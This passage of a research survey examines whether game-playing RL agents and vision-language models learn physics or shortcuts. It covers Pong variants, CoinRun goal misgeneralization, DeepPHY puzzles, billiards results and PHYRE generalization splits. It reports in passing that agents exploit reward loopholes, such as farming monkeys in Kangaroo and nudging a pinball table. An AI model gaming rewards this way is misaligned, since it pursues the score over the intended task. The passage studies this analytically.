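Five of the methods learn from pixels. DQN estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. C51 refines DQN by estimating a range of possible rewards instead of one average, and i-DQN refines it by learning several successive rounds of improvement at once. PPO and IMPALA adjust the policy more directly. PPO keeps each change small, and IMPALA trains one learner on experience from many copies of the game.

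The researchers also tested agents that work with objects, including SCoBots and the kind that Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) developed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. The latter hide the background and keep only the objects that matter for the task.

To check that the variants were easier, the researchers had people play 15 of the games, first in the original version and then in the simplified one. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 were included in the analysis after exclusions. The main text gives the number as 134 and does not explain the difference.

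People kept or improved their scores on 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA lost more than half of its score on 10 of the 15, while SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15.

The study measures a change in score relative to random play, with this formula:

change = [(*S*ᵥ − *R*ᵥ) − (*S*ₒ − *R*ₒ)] / |*S*ₒ − *R*ₒ|

Here *S* is the player's score, *R* is the score of random play, and the subscripts indicate the variant and the original. The table below applies the formula to LazyEnemy, assuming random play scores −20.7 in both versions.

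| Player | Ordinary Pong | LazyEnemy | Change relative to random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

DQN plays much better than IMPALA in ordinary Pong but much worse in the variant, so ranking the two by their ordinary scores would put the agent with the more fragile policy first. IMPALA's score drops only slightly in the variant, which shows that an agent that learns from pixels need not rely on the opponent's paddle.

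The people in this study lost both versions of Pong heavily, although the customary human reference score is a win by 14.6 points. In the variant, DQN loses by only about three points more than they do, so its fall from 19 is what distinguishes it from them. People gained only three points, which amounts to 55% because their starting score was very low.

### The argument from simplification

If an agent does worse in a harder version of a game, the added difficulty may fully explain the drop. A person who knows how balls bounce will still miss more of them when they fly twice as fast. Testing the agent in an easier version removes this explanation. If a player who had learned the intended solution would score at least as much in the easier version as in the original, then an agent that scores less must have learned something else.

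This argument is valid, but it shows only that the agent did not learn the intended solution, not what it learned instead. It also depends on the assumption that the intended solution would still have worked after the change.

One objection is that an easier scene is still unfamiliar. A pixel-based agent has to find the ball on the screen before it can respond to it, and its network may do this badly once the picture changes. The agent would then lose points even if its rule for playing were the intended one. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the HackAtari group, confirms that this problem is real. It found that new images for the objects were enough to break pixel-based agents in several games, even when the gameplay stayed the same. If an agent fails when a coconut is redrawn as a fireball, that is evidence of narrow vision, but not of an inability to judge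 the coconut's flight.

The objection is weaker for LazyEnemy, where nothing new appears on the screen. But the combination of a motionless paddle and an approaching ball is new to the agent, and a network could respond badly to it without using the paddle as its guide. This doubt doesn't apply to SCoBots, because its decision tree explicitly compares the two paddles, but for DQN the explanation is inferred from the pattern of scores. A useful control would be to recolour the opponent's paddle while it still follows the ball. If DQN kept most of its score with the new colour and its score still collapsed when the paddle stood still, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation of the collapse.

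The steadier results of the object-based agents are also consistent with this objection. These agents receive the positions of objects or a picture without its background, so fewer visual changes affect their input. They can still follow false cues, since the opponent's paddle is itself an object. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) notes that reasoning about objects does not remove the correlation between the paddle and the ball, and proposes that agents learn which object's motion causes the other's.

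Nobody has measured how much easier each variant is, so a loss of 60% in one game and 20% in another cannot show which policy is narrower. The first variant may have changed far more. A simplification may also remove a source of points. In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her young, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor brings more points, so agents tend to stay there and punch. Without the monkeys, their scores fall even though they had pursued the reward they were given effectively. The formula subtracts the score of random play in each version, which only partly corrects for this.

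Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge in *JAXtari* that some changes alter the objective, the difficulty or the best policy, and they recommend reporting each kind separately. Their collection includes a version of Asteroids that punishes the player for shooting. An agent with a fixed policy cannot learn of this penalty, so its failure there would be uninformative. Telling a model its objective can also change its score. In *AtariBench* (2026), which tests VLMs on Atari games, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that avoiding hits was the top priority raised its average reward from 177.9 to 195.4.

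The human study is meant to identify variants that are not really easier. People's scores fell in Ms. Pac-Man, so an agent's loss there could reflect greater difficulty rather than reliance on the wrong cue. In all, people failed to maintain their scores on two of the 15 games. The main result still holds, because even if both were among the 10 games where IMPALA lost more than half of its score, 8 clear cases would remain out of 13.

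The order of play is a bigger problem. Everyone played the original first, so practice could have kept their scores steady on the variant even if it was a little harder. Having half of the participants start with the variant would have solved this. People also kept learning as they played, while the agents' policies were fixed. Part of the gap between people and agents may therefore exist because people could adapt during the test, as agent B did after its first miss with the launcher.

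These objections weaken some findings more than others. The evidence for the paddle cue in Pong is strong because a readable decision tree and two different changes to the opponent point to the same rule. The results across 15 games show that the policies are narrow. They are much weaker evidence about physical understanding, since most of the variants remove an enemy or change its behaviour, and few involve how things move.

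### Breakout, pinball and CoinRun

Researchers had tested agents on altered arcade games long before HackAtari. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. *Schema Networks* (2017) describes a system that learns cause-and-effect rules in the game, such as that a ball hitting a brick earns a reward, and uses them to plan its moves. The researchers compared it with A3C, an RL method that learns a policy directly, on versions of Breakout with the same dynamics but a different layout. One version had an extra wall in the middle.

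Schema Networks scored higher than A3C in every version, even though A3C trained on twice as many frames and its average included only its best two attempts out of five. But A3C's 200,000 training frames were a hundredth of what Delfosse and colleagues gave their Pong agents, so A3C may never have learned to play well. The altered layouts were also not simplifications, so its low scores could partly reflect difficulty.

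*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) examined what trained agents attend to in Breakout and a pinball game. In Breakout, the agent played strategically. In the pinball game, it exploited a loophole by nudging the table, although real pinball machines penalise excessive nudging. An agent that scores this way is not playing as the designers intended, but it may control the ball very precisely. A shortcut can rely on how objects move in the game, so finding one does not prove that the agent has learned nothing about motion.

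The clearest false cue outside Pong is in CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The player starts at the far left and avoids obstacles to collect a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. Because the coin is always at the end of the level, an agent can learn to run right instead of looking for the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested for this by placing the coin at random. Agents often ran past it to the end of the level. The same study trained an agent in mazes where cheese was always in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. These agents could still get through a level or a maze, but they had learned the wrong place to go. This failure differs from that of a Pong agent that can no longer return the ball.

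This failure may not show up in the score either. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5% because the coin often lay in the way. The trained agent's small lead could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from looking for the coin, and it ran past coins that it could have collected.

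The CoinRun experiments also show how to prevent the problem. Agents pursued the coin more reliably when its position varied more often during training. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins placed anywhere else. The false cue has to fail often enough in training that the agent loses some reward by following it.

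How often a cue must fail before agents stop relying on it presumably depends on the task. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) provides one estimate for language-model agents trained with RL to use tools. The agents learned to choose a tool based on a superficial cue in the prompt rather than on whether the task required it. This habit largely disappeared when the cue matched the task less than about 80% of the time. A reward for using tools only when necessary also removed it, without making the agents worse at the tasks. The threshold may not carry over to video games, but in ordinary Pong the opponent's paddle is almost always a reliable cue, so agents have very little reason to stop using it during training.

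### Newer tests and newer agents

*JAXtari* makes it practical to vary the games during training. It rebuilds more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so researchers can change the rules in the code instead of editing memory. For example, the ladders in Kangaroo can now move. Two versions of Breakout change the physics, one by pulling the ball downward and the other by making it drift to the right. On a single graphics processor, an agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour.

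Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of these games and tested them on the variants with no further training. The agents performed worse in most cases, including on variants that simplified the game. This extends the 2025 finding to a wider range of changes, but PPO was already among the methods in that study, so the result does not show whether more recent kinds of agent have the same weakness.

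Some agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action, and train their policies on its predictions. In Pong, this seems to require the agent to represent the ball's motion. Lu and colleagues tested this with five agents in ordinary Pong by freezing each agent's trained world model and letting an outside player control the paddle inside it. All five models produced visible errors. The ball disappeared in one, reversed direction for no reason in another, and interacted with the paddle in impossible ways in a third.

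Lu and colleagues then trained a new policy for each agent from scratch, using only the agent's frozen world model, and tested it in the real game. The table shows the average margin in Pong. For the four agents that they tested in more games, it also shows the number of Atari games in which the new policy did worse than the original agent.

| Agent | Original agent in Pong | New policy in Pong | Games with a lower score |
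|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 | 23 of 26 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 | not tested |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 | 22 of 26 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 | 22 of 26 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 | 26 of 26 |

Four of the original agents win by a wide margin, but no new policy trained using their world models wins. Each original agent was trained only once, so the exact numbers could change if the training were repeated, but the losses are large and recur in most of the other games.

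The likely reason is that these agents alternate between playing the real game, updating the model and improving the policy. The model therefore only has to be useful in situations close to those the agent currently meets, and further play in the real game corrects its other errors. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as the explanation predicts, but Simulus did not, so it can be only part of the answer.

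The size of the ball also matters. A model trained to reproduce the whole screen incurs little penalty for leaving out a ball of a few pixels. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the area around the ball, policies trained inside four of the five models improved by 6 to 12 points, although all of them still lost on average. These experiments used the ordinary opponent, whose paddle still shows the ball's height even when a model leaves out the ball. Whether the winning agents use this cue is unknown, and running them against LazyEnemy would test this directly.

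## Physics puzzles solved without physical planning

In Pong, the ball moves in straight lines and rebounds, but there is no gravity, friction or collapsing towers. A game that simulates all of these should be harder to win by a shortcut. Xu and colleagues built DeepPHY on that expectation, as an alternative to story-driven games. It combines six environments, each running on a physics engine.

| Environment | Task | What the model chooses | Tests | Limit |
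|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE | Add a ball so that the green ball touches a target | One of 25 cells and one of 5 sizes | 1,000 puzzles | 10 tries |
| I-PHYRE | Remove blocks so that the red balls fall out of the scene | Which blocks to remove, and when | 40 puzzles | 10 tries |
| Kinetix | Make a green shape touch a blue one and avoid red ones | Settings for up to 4 motors and 2 thrusters | 74 levels | 16 decisions |
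| Pooltool | Pot the nine-ball | One of 3 speeds and one of 9 points to strike | 100 games | 15 shots |
| Angry Birds | Destroy all the pigs with a slingshot | Angle and power | 34 levels | The birds supplied |
| Cut the Rope | Deliver a piece of candy to a small monster | Commands such as cutting a rope or waiting | 88 levels | 10 tries |

VLMs are often unreliable at writing exact coordinates or forces, so Xu and colleagues replaced most free choices with short menus. They also numbered the movable parts in several environments and paused Cut the Rope while the model decided. These changes keep a model from failing merely because it clicked in the wrong place, but they also help a player that guesses at random, which has 125 options in PHYRE and only 27 in Pooltool. A coarse menu may also leave some puzzles with no winning option, in which case even a perfect player would score below 100%.

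In PHYRE and I-PHYRE, the model submits a complete plan. If the plan fails, the model receives feedback on how it failed and starts again from the same position. In the other four, it acts step by step. Xu and colleagues used two prompt formats. With the direct prompt, the model receives the rules, the scene and its earlier failures, and only has to choose an action. With the prediction prompt, it also has to predict what that action will cause. The scores below are from the direct prompt unless noted otherwise.

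### A perfect score at billiards

Pooltool is a billiards simulator that models spin, friction and collisions between balls. In DeepPHY's version, the player has to pot the nine-ball within fifteen shots, always aiming at the lowest-numbered ball on the table. Good players think about where the cue ball will stop, because its position determines how hard the next shot is. They control this with top spin, which makes the cue ball roll on after it hits another ball, and bottom spin, which pulls it back.

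GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, potted the nine-ball in all 100 games, while random play succeeded in 48%. Two of the researchers, neither an expert, also succeeded every time, so the model scores exactly 1 on the human-normalised scale. The model needed 7.5 shots on average, and the researchers needed 12.3.

GPT-4o-mini reached this score by choosing medium speed and top spin on every shot. Xu and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, which removes most of the randomness from their output. According to the appendix, GPT-4o-mini won on the eighth shot in every game. Xu and colleagues write in the main text that the models generally use maximum power along the most direct path to a pocket, but GPT-4o-mini used medium speed. It did not choose the direct path either, because the environment automatically aims each shot at the lowest-numbered ball.

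The same command can fail seven times and then succeed because the table changes between shots. Potted balls stay off the table, and the remaining balls stay where the last shot left them. Once the other balls are gone, the automatic aim points straight at the nine-ball. The simulator is also deterministic, so a fixed command from the same starting layout always leads to the same result.

The hundred games may therefore be little more informative than one or two. With the prediction prompt, GPT-4o-mini won exactly 50% of its games, and every win came on the second shot. The much smaller Qwen-3B did the same with the direct prompt. These results would be expected if the games were copies of two starting layouts and the fixed shot happened to solve one of them. Two layouts would also explain why GPT-4o-mini's average is 7.5 shots when the appendix gives eight.

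Xu and colleagues call the perfect score misleading, and the overview figure in the published version gives 72.5% as the best billiards result instead. They found that no model planned with the finer physics of billiards, and that models rarely used side spin to change an angle or top and bottom spin to position the cue ball for the next shot. Other results also make it unlikely that GPT-4o-mini is unusually good at physics. It did worse than random play on I-PHYRE and Cut the Rope, while GPT-o3, the best model on PHYRE and I-PHYRE, won only 25.7% of its billiards games.

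A DQN agent in Pong at least had to watch the opponent's paddle, but GPT-4o-mini could have won these games without looking at the table. Shuffling the balls before each game would be a simple way to test whether a player relies on a fixed command. Such a command would work in only some layouts, while a player that controls the cue ball should keep most of its score.

Xu and colleagues regard the models that varied their shots as better players because they adjusted their strategy after a failure. But varying shots is weak evidence of planning, because a player choosing shots at random would also vary them. It would be stronger evidence if a model regularly left the cue ball in a good position for its next shot.

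### How repeated tries raise a score

Suppose that each try at a puzzle succeeds with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before. All *K* tries fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

A small *p* can therefore produce a respectable score. *ICPRL* (Xu, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which trains small models on two of the environments, measured random play on PHYRE again. Random play solved 1.5% of the puzzles on the first try and 10.8% after ten tries, compared with the 14.0% that the formula gives for ten tries.

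The measured figure is lower because the puzzles are not equally difficult. Suppose a random player has a 7.5% chance per try of solving each puzzle in one fifth of the set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its average on the first try is still 1.5%, but after ten tries it will have solved 54% of the easier group, or 10.8% of all the puzzles. These proportions are invented, and other mixtures would give the same total, but any difference in difficulty lowers the score below the formula's value. This is because extra tries help little on puzzles the player usually solves at once and don't help at all on puzzles it can never solve.

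The original DeepPHY tests used a different selection of puzzles and a coarser menu. In those tests, the success rate of random play rose from 1.1% to 7.6% on PHYRE, where the formula predicts 10.7%. On I-PHYRE it rose from 20.5% to 62.5%, far below the predicted 90%, so the 40 I-PHYRE puzzles must differ greatly in difficulty.

Billiards departs from the formula in the opposite direction. Random play potted the nine-ball on the first shot in 2.3% of games, which implies a success rate of 30% after fifteen shots, but the measured rate was 48%. Unequal difficulty cannot explain a score above the prediction, so the later shots must have been easier on average, which fits with the table gradually emptying.

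A model's score can also exceed the formula because the model learns from its failures. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 1.5% of the PHYRE puzzles on its first try and 16.4% within ten, more than the 14.0% that independent guesses would give, so its later tries were evidently better than its first. But it could have improved without learning any physics. The prompt lists the failed choices and forbids the model to repeat them. It also reports when a ball overlapped another object, so a model can improve by avoiding illegal positions.

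Repeated tries also favor variety, so a model can fall below the random baseline even if its first guess is much better than a random one. Qwen-3B solved 35.8% of the I-PHYRE puzzles on its first try, more than Claude 4.0 Opus, but only 38.3% after ten. It apparently had a stock plan that worked on about a third of the puzzles. Random play began at 20.5% and overtook Qwen-3B by the fourth try because it kept doing something different.

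The difference between good and random play shrinks with enough tries. Xu and colleagues also counted how many of the 40 I-PHYRE puzzles each player solved in at least one of three runs of ten tries. GPT-o3 solved 87.5% and random play solved 82.5%, a difference of two puzzles. On PHYRE, random play solved 22.7% of the puzzles over five runs, roughly the share that GPT-o3 solved in one run.

### Results against random play and people

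The next table gives the final success rates in per cent. Xu and colleagues report human scores for only three of the environments.

| Environment | Random play | Best model | Human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYRE, ten tries | 7.64 | 23.06 (GPT-o3) | none |
| I-PHYRE, ten tries | 62.50 | 81.67 (GPT-o3) | none |
| Kinetix, numbered parts | 21.40 | 26.89 (GPT-o3) | none |
| Pooltool, fifteen shots | 48.00 | 100 (GPT-4o-mini) | 100 |
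| Angry Birds | 17.65 | 41.18 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 64.71 |
| Cut the Rope | 11.36 | 26.14 (Claude 4.0 Opus) | 41.36 |

GPT-o3's final score of 81.67% on I-PHYRE is less impressive when compared with random play, which only five models beat. Xu and colleagues take the score as evidence that the leading models can plan a sequence of events in time. GPT-o3's first-try score of 39.2%, almost twice the random rate, supports that claim better. But Qwen-3B's results show that even a good first-try score can come from a stock plan.

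On PHYRE, GPT-o3 solved three times as many puzzles as random play, which is unlikely to be luck across 1,000 puzzles, but it still failed on more than three quarters of them. No model solved more than 3% on its first try with the direct prompt, so these models had very limited ability to foresee a chain of collisions from a still picture.

The best models scored 0.50 in Angry Birds and 0.49 in Cut the Rope, on a human-normalised scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human average. The human averages come from two of the researchers in Angry Birds and five crowd workers in Cut the Rope, and Xu and colleagues offer them only as a rough guide. In Angry Birds, the models sometimes hit an exposed pig directly but rarely found the block whose removal would bring down a tower. In Cut the Rope, they often cut a rope too early, before the candy had gained enough speed.

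Some of these failures concern perception rather than motion. Xu and colleagues showed two leading models a Cut the Rope level with four ropes and asked how the ropes were connected. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted three ropes and corrected itself after a hint. GPT-o3 counted four but described the wrong connections both before and after the hint. The game's numbered labels give the position of each pin, but a model still has to see which rope leads from each pin to the candy.

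Angry Birds also awards up to three stars for a completed level. Models and human players both averaged about two stars on the levels they completed, and Xu and colleagues infer that the models' successful solutions were often of respectable quality. But random play averaged 2.33 stars on the six levels it completed. The average covers only completed levels, so a weak player that wins only the easiest ones can match or beat a strong player that also completes hard ones with fewer stars.

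In Kinetix, the advantage over random play was much smaller on harder levels. The ten small levels need little coordination, and Claude 4.0 Opus solved 68% of them when the parts were numbered, against 35% for random play. On the 40 large levels, which include walking robots, the best score with the same prompt and numbered parts was 10%, against 7% for random play.

### Describing a motion and choosing an action

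The prediction prompt lowered the final score of twelve models on PHYRE and raised that of only four. GPT-o3 fell from 81.7% to 76.7% on I-PHYRE, and Claude 4.0 Opus fell from 71.7% to 51.3%. The prompt should help a model that understands what its actions will do, because writing the prediction makes it think about the consequences of an action, and it might notice that the action will fail.

In one Kinetix level, Claude 4.0 Sonnet controlled a robotic arm that had to reach a green object. It predicted that the arm would swing right and extend towards the object. This was a sensible account of what needed to happen, but the model's command did not produce that movement. Four decisions later it gave a similar prediction and the same command, and by its twelfth decision it had changed only one of the command's six numbers. In another level, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly predicted that its first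 command would move a shape up and to the right. It then repeated the command without allowing for the speed the shape had already gained, and the shape hit an obstacle.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' physical understanding is largely descriptive. The models can describe a motion but cannot turn that description into the command that produces it. The two cases fit this conclusion, although a correct description may require very little knowledge. In the launcher example, a model could correctly predict that the ball will rise, curve downward and land to the right whether it is launched at 15° or 40°, but only the 15° shot hits the target. Choosing the angle requires numerical information that the description leaves out.

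The prediction may also describe the intended motion instead of the motion the command will produce. In Kinetix, a command is a list of numbers in which 1 turns a motor one way and 2 turns it the other way. A model that confuses the two can describe the right motion and send the opposite command. Such a model has not learned the controls, but people also need a few tries to learn which way an unfamiliar lever works. Repeating the command after several failures is more revealing, because the model had earlier pictures and distances showing that it was not getting closer.

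Asking for one prediction about one action is a weak test of planning, because planning involves comparing several possible actions and picking the one with the best predicted result. The *ICPRL* study comes closer to testing this. When GPT-o3 had to propose actions and also predict which of them would succeed, its score on PHYRE fell from 30.8% to 25.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 22.1% to 12.3%. Part of the problem, then, is that the models' predictions were too inaccurate to improve on their first choices.

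The effect of the prediction prompt also varied more than the general conclusion suggests. Claude 4.0 Sonnet rose from 2.5% to 12.9% on PHYRE and from 44% to 63% at billiards, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on I-PHYRE and dropped from 68% to 43% at billiards. If billiards scores depend on which fixed habit a model follows, rewording the prompt can change them a lot without changing what the model understands.

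### Newer models in the same environments

All the models in the original DeepPHY tests date from mid-2025 or earlier. Memery and Subr (2026), in *Discovering High Level Patterns from Simulation Traces*, tested newer open models from the Qwen family on three of the environments and varied the feedback. In one condition, a model saw images of the result of its failed action, as in DeepPHY. In another, it received the initial image and a list of events, such as a collision between two named balls or a rebound from a cushion. Small programs produced this list from the simulator's record of positions. The table gives success rates in per cent after at most ten tries, for the smallest model and one of the two largest.

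| Model and feedback | PHYRE | I-PHYRE | Pooltool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B, images | 8.1 | 21.1 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, list of events | 9.3 | 36.1 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, images | 13.2 | 45.4 | 49.4 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, list of events | 22.2 | 55.5 | 86.5 |

With images alone, Qwen3.6 27B scores 45.0% on I-PHYRE, the same as the older Qwen-72B, which has more than twice as many parameters. Its PHYRE score is slightly higher than Qwen-72B's 10.1%, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because Memery and Subr used a finer grid with fewer ball sizes. Even when the model is given the list of events, its I-PHYRE score remains below the 62.5% that random play reached in the original tests.

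The list of events helped every tested model in all three environments. Since the models were the same in both conditions, part of their difficulty must be in working out from pictures what happened during a failed try. A model that doesn't detect that the ball clipped a ledge cannot correct for it, however well it predicts collisions. Even with this help, the best model solved fewer than a quarter of the PHYRE puzzles, and the remaining failures need another explanation.

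The billiards scores rose most. In preliminary runs with the original fifteen shots they came close to 100%, so Memery and Subr allowed only ten. The higher scores are weak evidence of better planning, since GPT-4o-mini had already reached 100% within nine shots by repeating one command. Even the 2-billion-parameter model won 70% of its games with the list of events, but it solved only 9% of the PHYRE puzzles. The list may have helped the model plan its shots, or it may only have prompted the model to try a different shot after each miss.

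These newer results cover small and medium-sized open models, so they do not show how a leading model of late 2026 would do. GPT-6 Astra has completed Portal, where the player has to use the speed gained in a fall, so GPT-o3's 23% on PHYRE is probably no longer the limit. To find out, researchers would need to test such a model on PHYRE, reporting first-try scores and a random baseline for the same menu, and on billiards, with the balls in a new position for every game.

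## Testing on new puzzles and new kinds of puzzle

Outsiders rarely know which puzzles were in a VLM's training data, so they cannot tell whether a test puzzle is new to it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training an agent themselves and holding back some puzzles for the test. They can also decide how much the test puzzles differ from the training puzzles.

Suppose an Angry Birds template has a round block at the top of a ramp and a pig at the bottom, and the player has to set the block rolling. To test local generalisation, a researcher generates 100 versions with the objects in slightly different places, trains an agent on 80 of them and tests it on the other 20. To test broad generalisation, the researcher trains the agent on several templates that involve rolling, then tests it on one that looks different but depends on the same physical rule. In the new template, for example,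 the bird itself may have to roll along a flat surface.

An agent that has learned which shot suits which layout should pass the local test and fail the broad one. In the launcher example, the version of agent A that has stored an angle for every distance would be such an agent. An agent that has learned how round objects roll should pass both tests.

### Familiar and new templates in PHYRE

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) was among the first sets of physics puzzles to include separate splits for testing on new puzzles and on new kinds of puzzle. The player adds one ball, or two in the harder tier, and has up to 100 attempts to make the two target objects touch for at least three seconds.

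In the within-template split, an agent trains on 80 of the 100 puzzles from every template and is tested on the remaining 20. In the cross-template split, it trains on all the puzzles from 20 of a tier's 25 templates and is tested on those from the other five. Each test contains 500 puzzles, and the researchers average the results over ten ways of dividing the puzzles, called folds.

They score agents with a measure called AUCCESS, which gives more credit for solving a puzzle in fewer attempts. If *s*ₖ is the percentage of puzzles that the agent solves within *k* attempts, then

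AUCCESS = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ / Σ *w*ₖ, where *w*ₖ = log(*k* + 1) − log(*k*) and *k* runs from 1 to 100

Most of the logarithms cancel when the weights are added up, so a puzzle first solved on attempt *n* scores 1 − log *n* / log 101. A puzzle solved on the first attempt scores 1 point, on the second 0.85, on the tenth 0.50 and on the hundredth almost nothing. An agent that solves one puzzle on its first attempt, one on its second, one on its tenth and a fourth not at all scores (1 + 0.85 + 0.50 + 0) / 4, which is 0.59, or 59 on the usual scale to 100.

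Very different agents can have the same AUCCESS. A score of 50 could come from an agent that solves every puzzle on its tenth attempt, or from one that solves half the puzzles on its first attempt and never solves the rest.

The table shows the original results. The fixed list tries 10,000 random placements on the training puzzles, ranks them by how many puzzles they solve, and then works through this ranking in the test. It has a separate ranking for each familiar template, but for new templates it uses a single ranking and ignores the picture. The DQN agent uses the picture to rate placements and tries them in order, starting with the highest rated.

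| Player | One ball, familiar templates | One ball, new templates | Two balls, familiar templates | Two balls, new templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Fixed list | 2.4 | 18.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |
| DQN that keeps learning during the test | 77.6 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 39.6 |

DQN's scores fit the prediction for an agent that has learned layouts. Within ten attempts at each one-ball puzzle, it solved 81% of puzzles from familiar templates and 35% from new ones. But its success on familiar templates cannot come from remembering ball positions alone, because the fixed list contains only remembered positions and scores below random play. DQN must have learned to relate the placement to the picture. The list may score so low because its top placements are often close together and so tend to fail together.

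DQN's one-ball score on new templates rose from 36.8 to 56.2 when the agent learned during the test. It updates its network after each test puzzle, using the results of up to 100 attempts. After a few dozen puzzles from a new template, that template is no longer new to the agent, so the higher score reflects both broad and local generalisation.

A December 2023 survey by Melnik and colleagues lists the best later results. With one ball, the highest scores were 86 on familiar templates and 56 on new ones. With two balls, they were 77 and 24. After four years of work, the best two-ball score on new templates was about one point higher than the original DQN's, although few researchers had attempted that tier. The best one-ball score on new templates only equalled that of the 2019 agent that kept learning during the test.

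### Reasons for the lower scores on new templates

In the one-ball tier, random play scores almost the same in both splits, so the new templates are on average no harder to solve by luck. This is evidence against one possible explanation, that the test templates are harder. But the scores match only when averaged over all ten folds. Each fold has just five test templates, and random play's score ranges from 3.8 to 22.5 across folds. DQN's two lowest scores, 19.0 and 22.8, came in the two folds where random play also did worst. A single fold's result may therefore depend more on which templates it contains than on the agent.

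Random play is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. It shows what fraction of possible placements solve a puzzle, but not how hard it is to predict what a placement will do. For example, a puzzle with one small target directly below the ball is difficult for a random player, even though it is easy for anyone who knows that balls fall.

Another explanation is that the training puzzles did not teach what the test required. Xue, Pinto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Phy-Q as a Measure for Physical Reasoning Intelligence* that PHYRE does not guarantee that the training templates cover the rules needed for the test templates. If every template that depends on tipping over a jar were in the test set, an agent might fail because it had never had a chance to learn about jars. They add that even a player who knows the right idea usually needs several attempts to solve a PHYRE puzzle, because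 the ball has to be in exactly the right place.

Success on a new template can also mislead. The fixed list, which doesn't depend on the puzzle, solved 15% of the one-ball puzzles from new templates within ten attempts, while random play solved 7%. Some placements must therefore be useful in many templates, and an agent could learn them and beat random play on new templates without understanding the scene.

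Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, came closer to finding out what agents lack by comparing two ways of solving the one-ball puzzles. The first uses RPIN, a network that predicts how the objects will move over the next ten time steps and then judges whether the attempt will succeed. The second uses an ordinary image classifier to estimate the chance of success directly from the opening scene with the ball in place.

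| Method | Familiar templates | New templates |
|---|---|---|
| RPIN, which predicts motion | 85.5 | 50.9 |
| Image classifier | 84.2 | 56.3 |
| Video classifier with eight true frames | about 95 | about 95 |

The classifier did about as well as RPIN on familiar templates and better on new ones, although nobody had trained it to predict motion. An AUCCESS above 80 on familiar templates is therefore possible without an explicit prediction of what the objects will do. (Melnik and colleagues give RPIN's score on new templates as 42, which would make its drop even larger.)

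For the last row, Li and colleagues gave a video classifier eight frames from the simulator, one second apart. The difference between familiar and new templates disappeared. This is good evidence that the new templates are not difficult in some other way, such as having goals that are hard to recognise. But the frames may show the two objects already touching, in which case the classifier only has to recognise a visible success. The result shows that accurate predictions of motion would be enough to solve the puzzles, but it does not show that the classifier can reason about motion.

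Replacing the true frames with predicted ones removed the advantage. Small errors in the predicted motion added up over time, and the scores were no better than the image classifier's, and worse on some tasks. An agent with a component that predicts motion may therefore still score no higher than one that judges from a still picture.

### One physical rule, several templates

Phy-Q addresses the objection that a test may require rules missing from the training puzzles. Its 75 Angry Birds templates belong to 15 scenarios, such as rolling, falling, sliding, bouncing and choosing a block of the right weight. Each scenario has two to eight templates, which Xue and colleagues say can be solved with the same general rule. An agent trains on some of a scenario's templates and is tested on the others. A built-in aiming aid computes the bird's flight path, so players do not fail merely because of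 poor aim.

The researchers trained four agents based on DQN. Two received a description of the objects on the screen and passed about 33% of new puzzles from familiar templates, but only 12% and 14% of puzzles from new templates in the same scenario. The other two received screenshots and passed about 24% of the puzzles from familiar templates, but only 9% and 10% of those from new ones. The average pass rate of each pair fell by roughly 60%.

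Xue and colleagues also tested agents with hand-written rules. These agents do no training, so they should do worse on the new templates if those templates are harder. The three best, all former winners of an annual Angry Birds competition for AI, passed 14% to 15% of the puzzles in the local test. In the broad test, they passed roughly 20%, almost twice as many as the learning agents. The drop in the learning agents' scores therefore has little to do with harder templates.

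However, even the better learning agents failed two thirds of Phy-Q's local test. An agent that has mastered familiar layouts but fails on new ones has learned something too narrow, while an agent that does badly on both may just be a weak learner. PHYRE's drop from 78 to 37 is therefore clearer evidence of narrow learning than Phy-Q's drop from 33% to 13%.

Whether two templates need the same rule is also a matter of judgement. In one of the training templates for bouncing, the player bounces the bird up from a low surface to reach a pig. One of the test templates differs only in having a big pig. The scenario about shapes requires much more generalization. In one training template, the player should hit a triangular block instead of a round one, because the triangle's corners can reach the pig. In one test template, the player should hit a round block instead of a square one, because it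 can roll. The official rule for this scenario is to move or destroy the object with the correct shape, but it doesn't specify which shape is correct, so an agent could learn everything it can from the training templates and still choose the wrong block.

To compare agents with people, Xue and colleagues calculate a score modelled on IQ. They take the difference between the agent's pass rate *P* and the average human pass rate in each scenario, divide it by the standard deviation σ of the human pass rates, and average the results:

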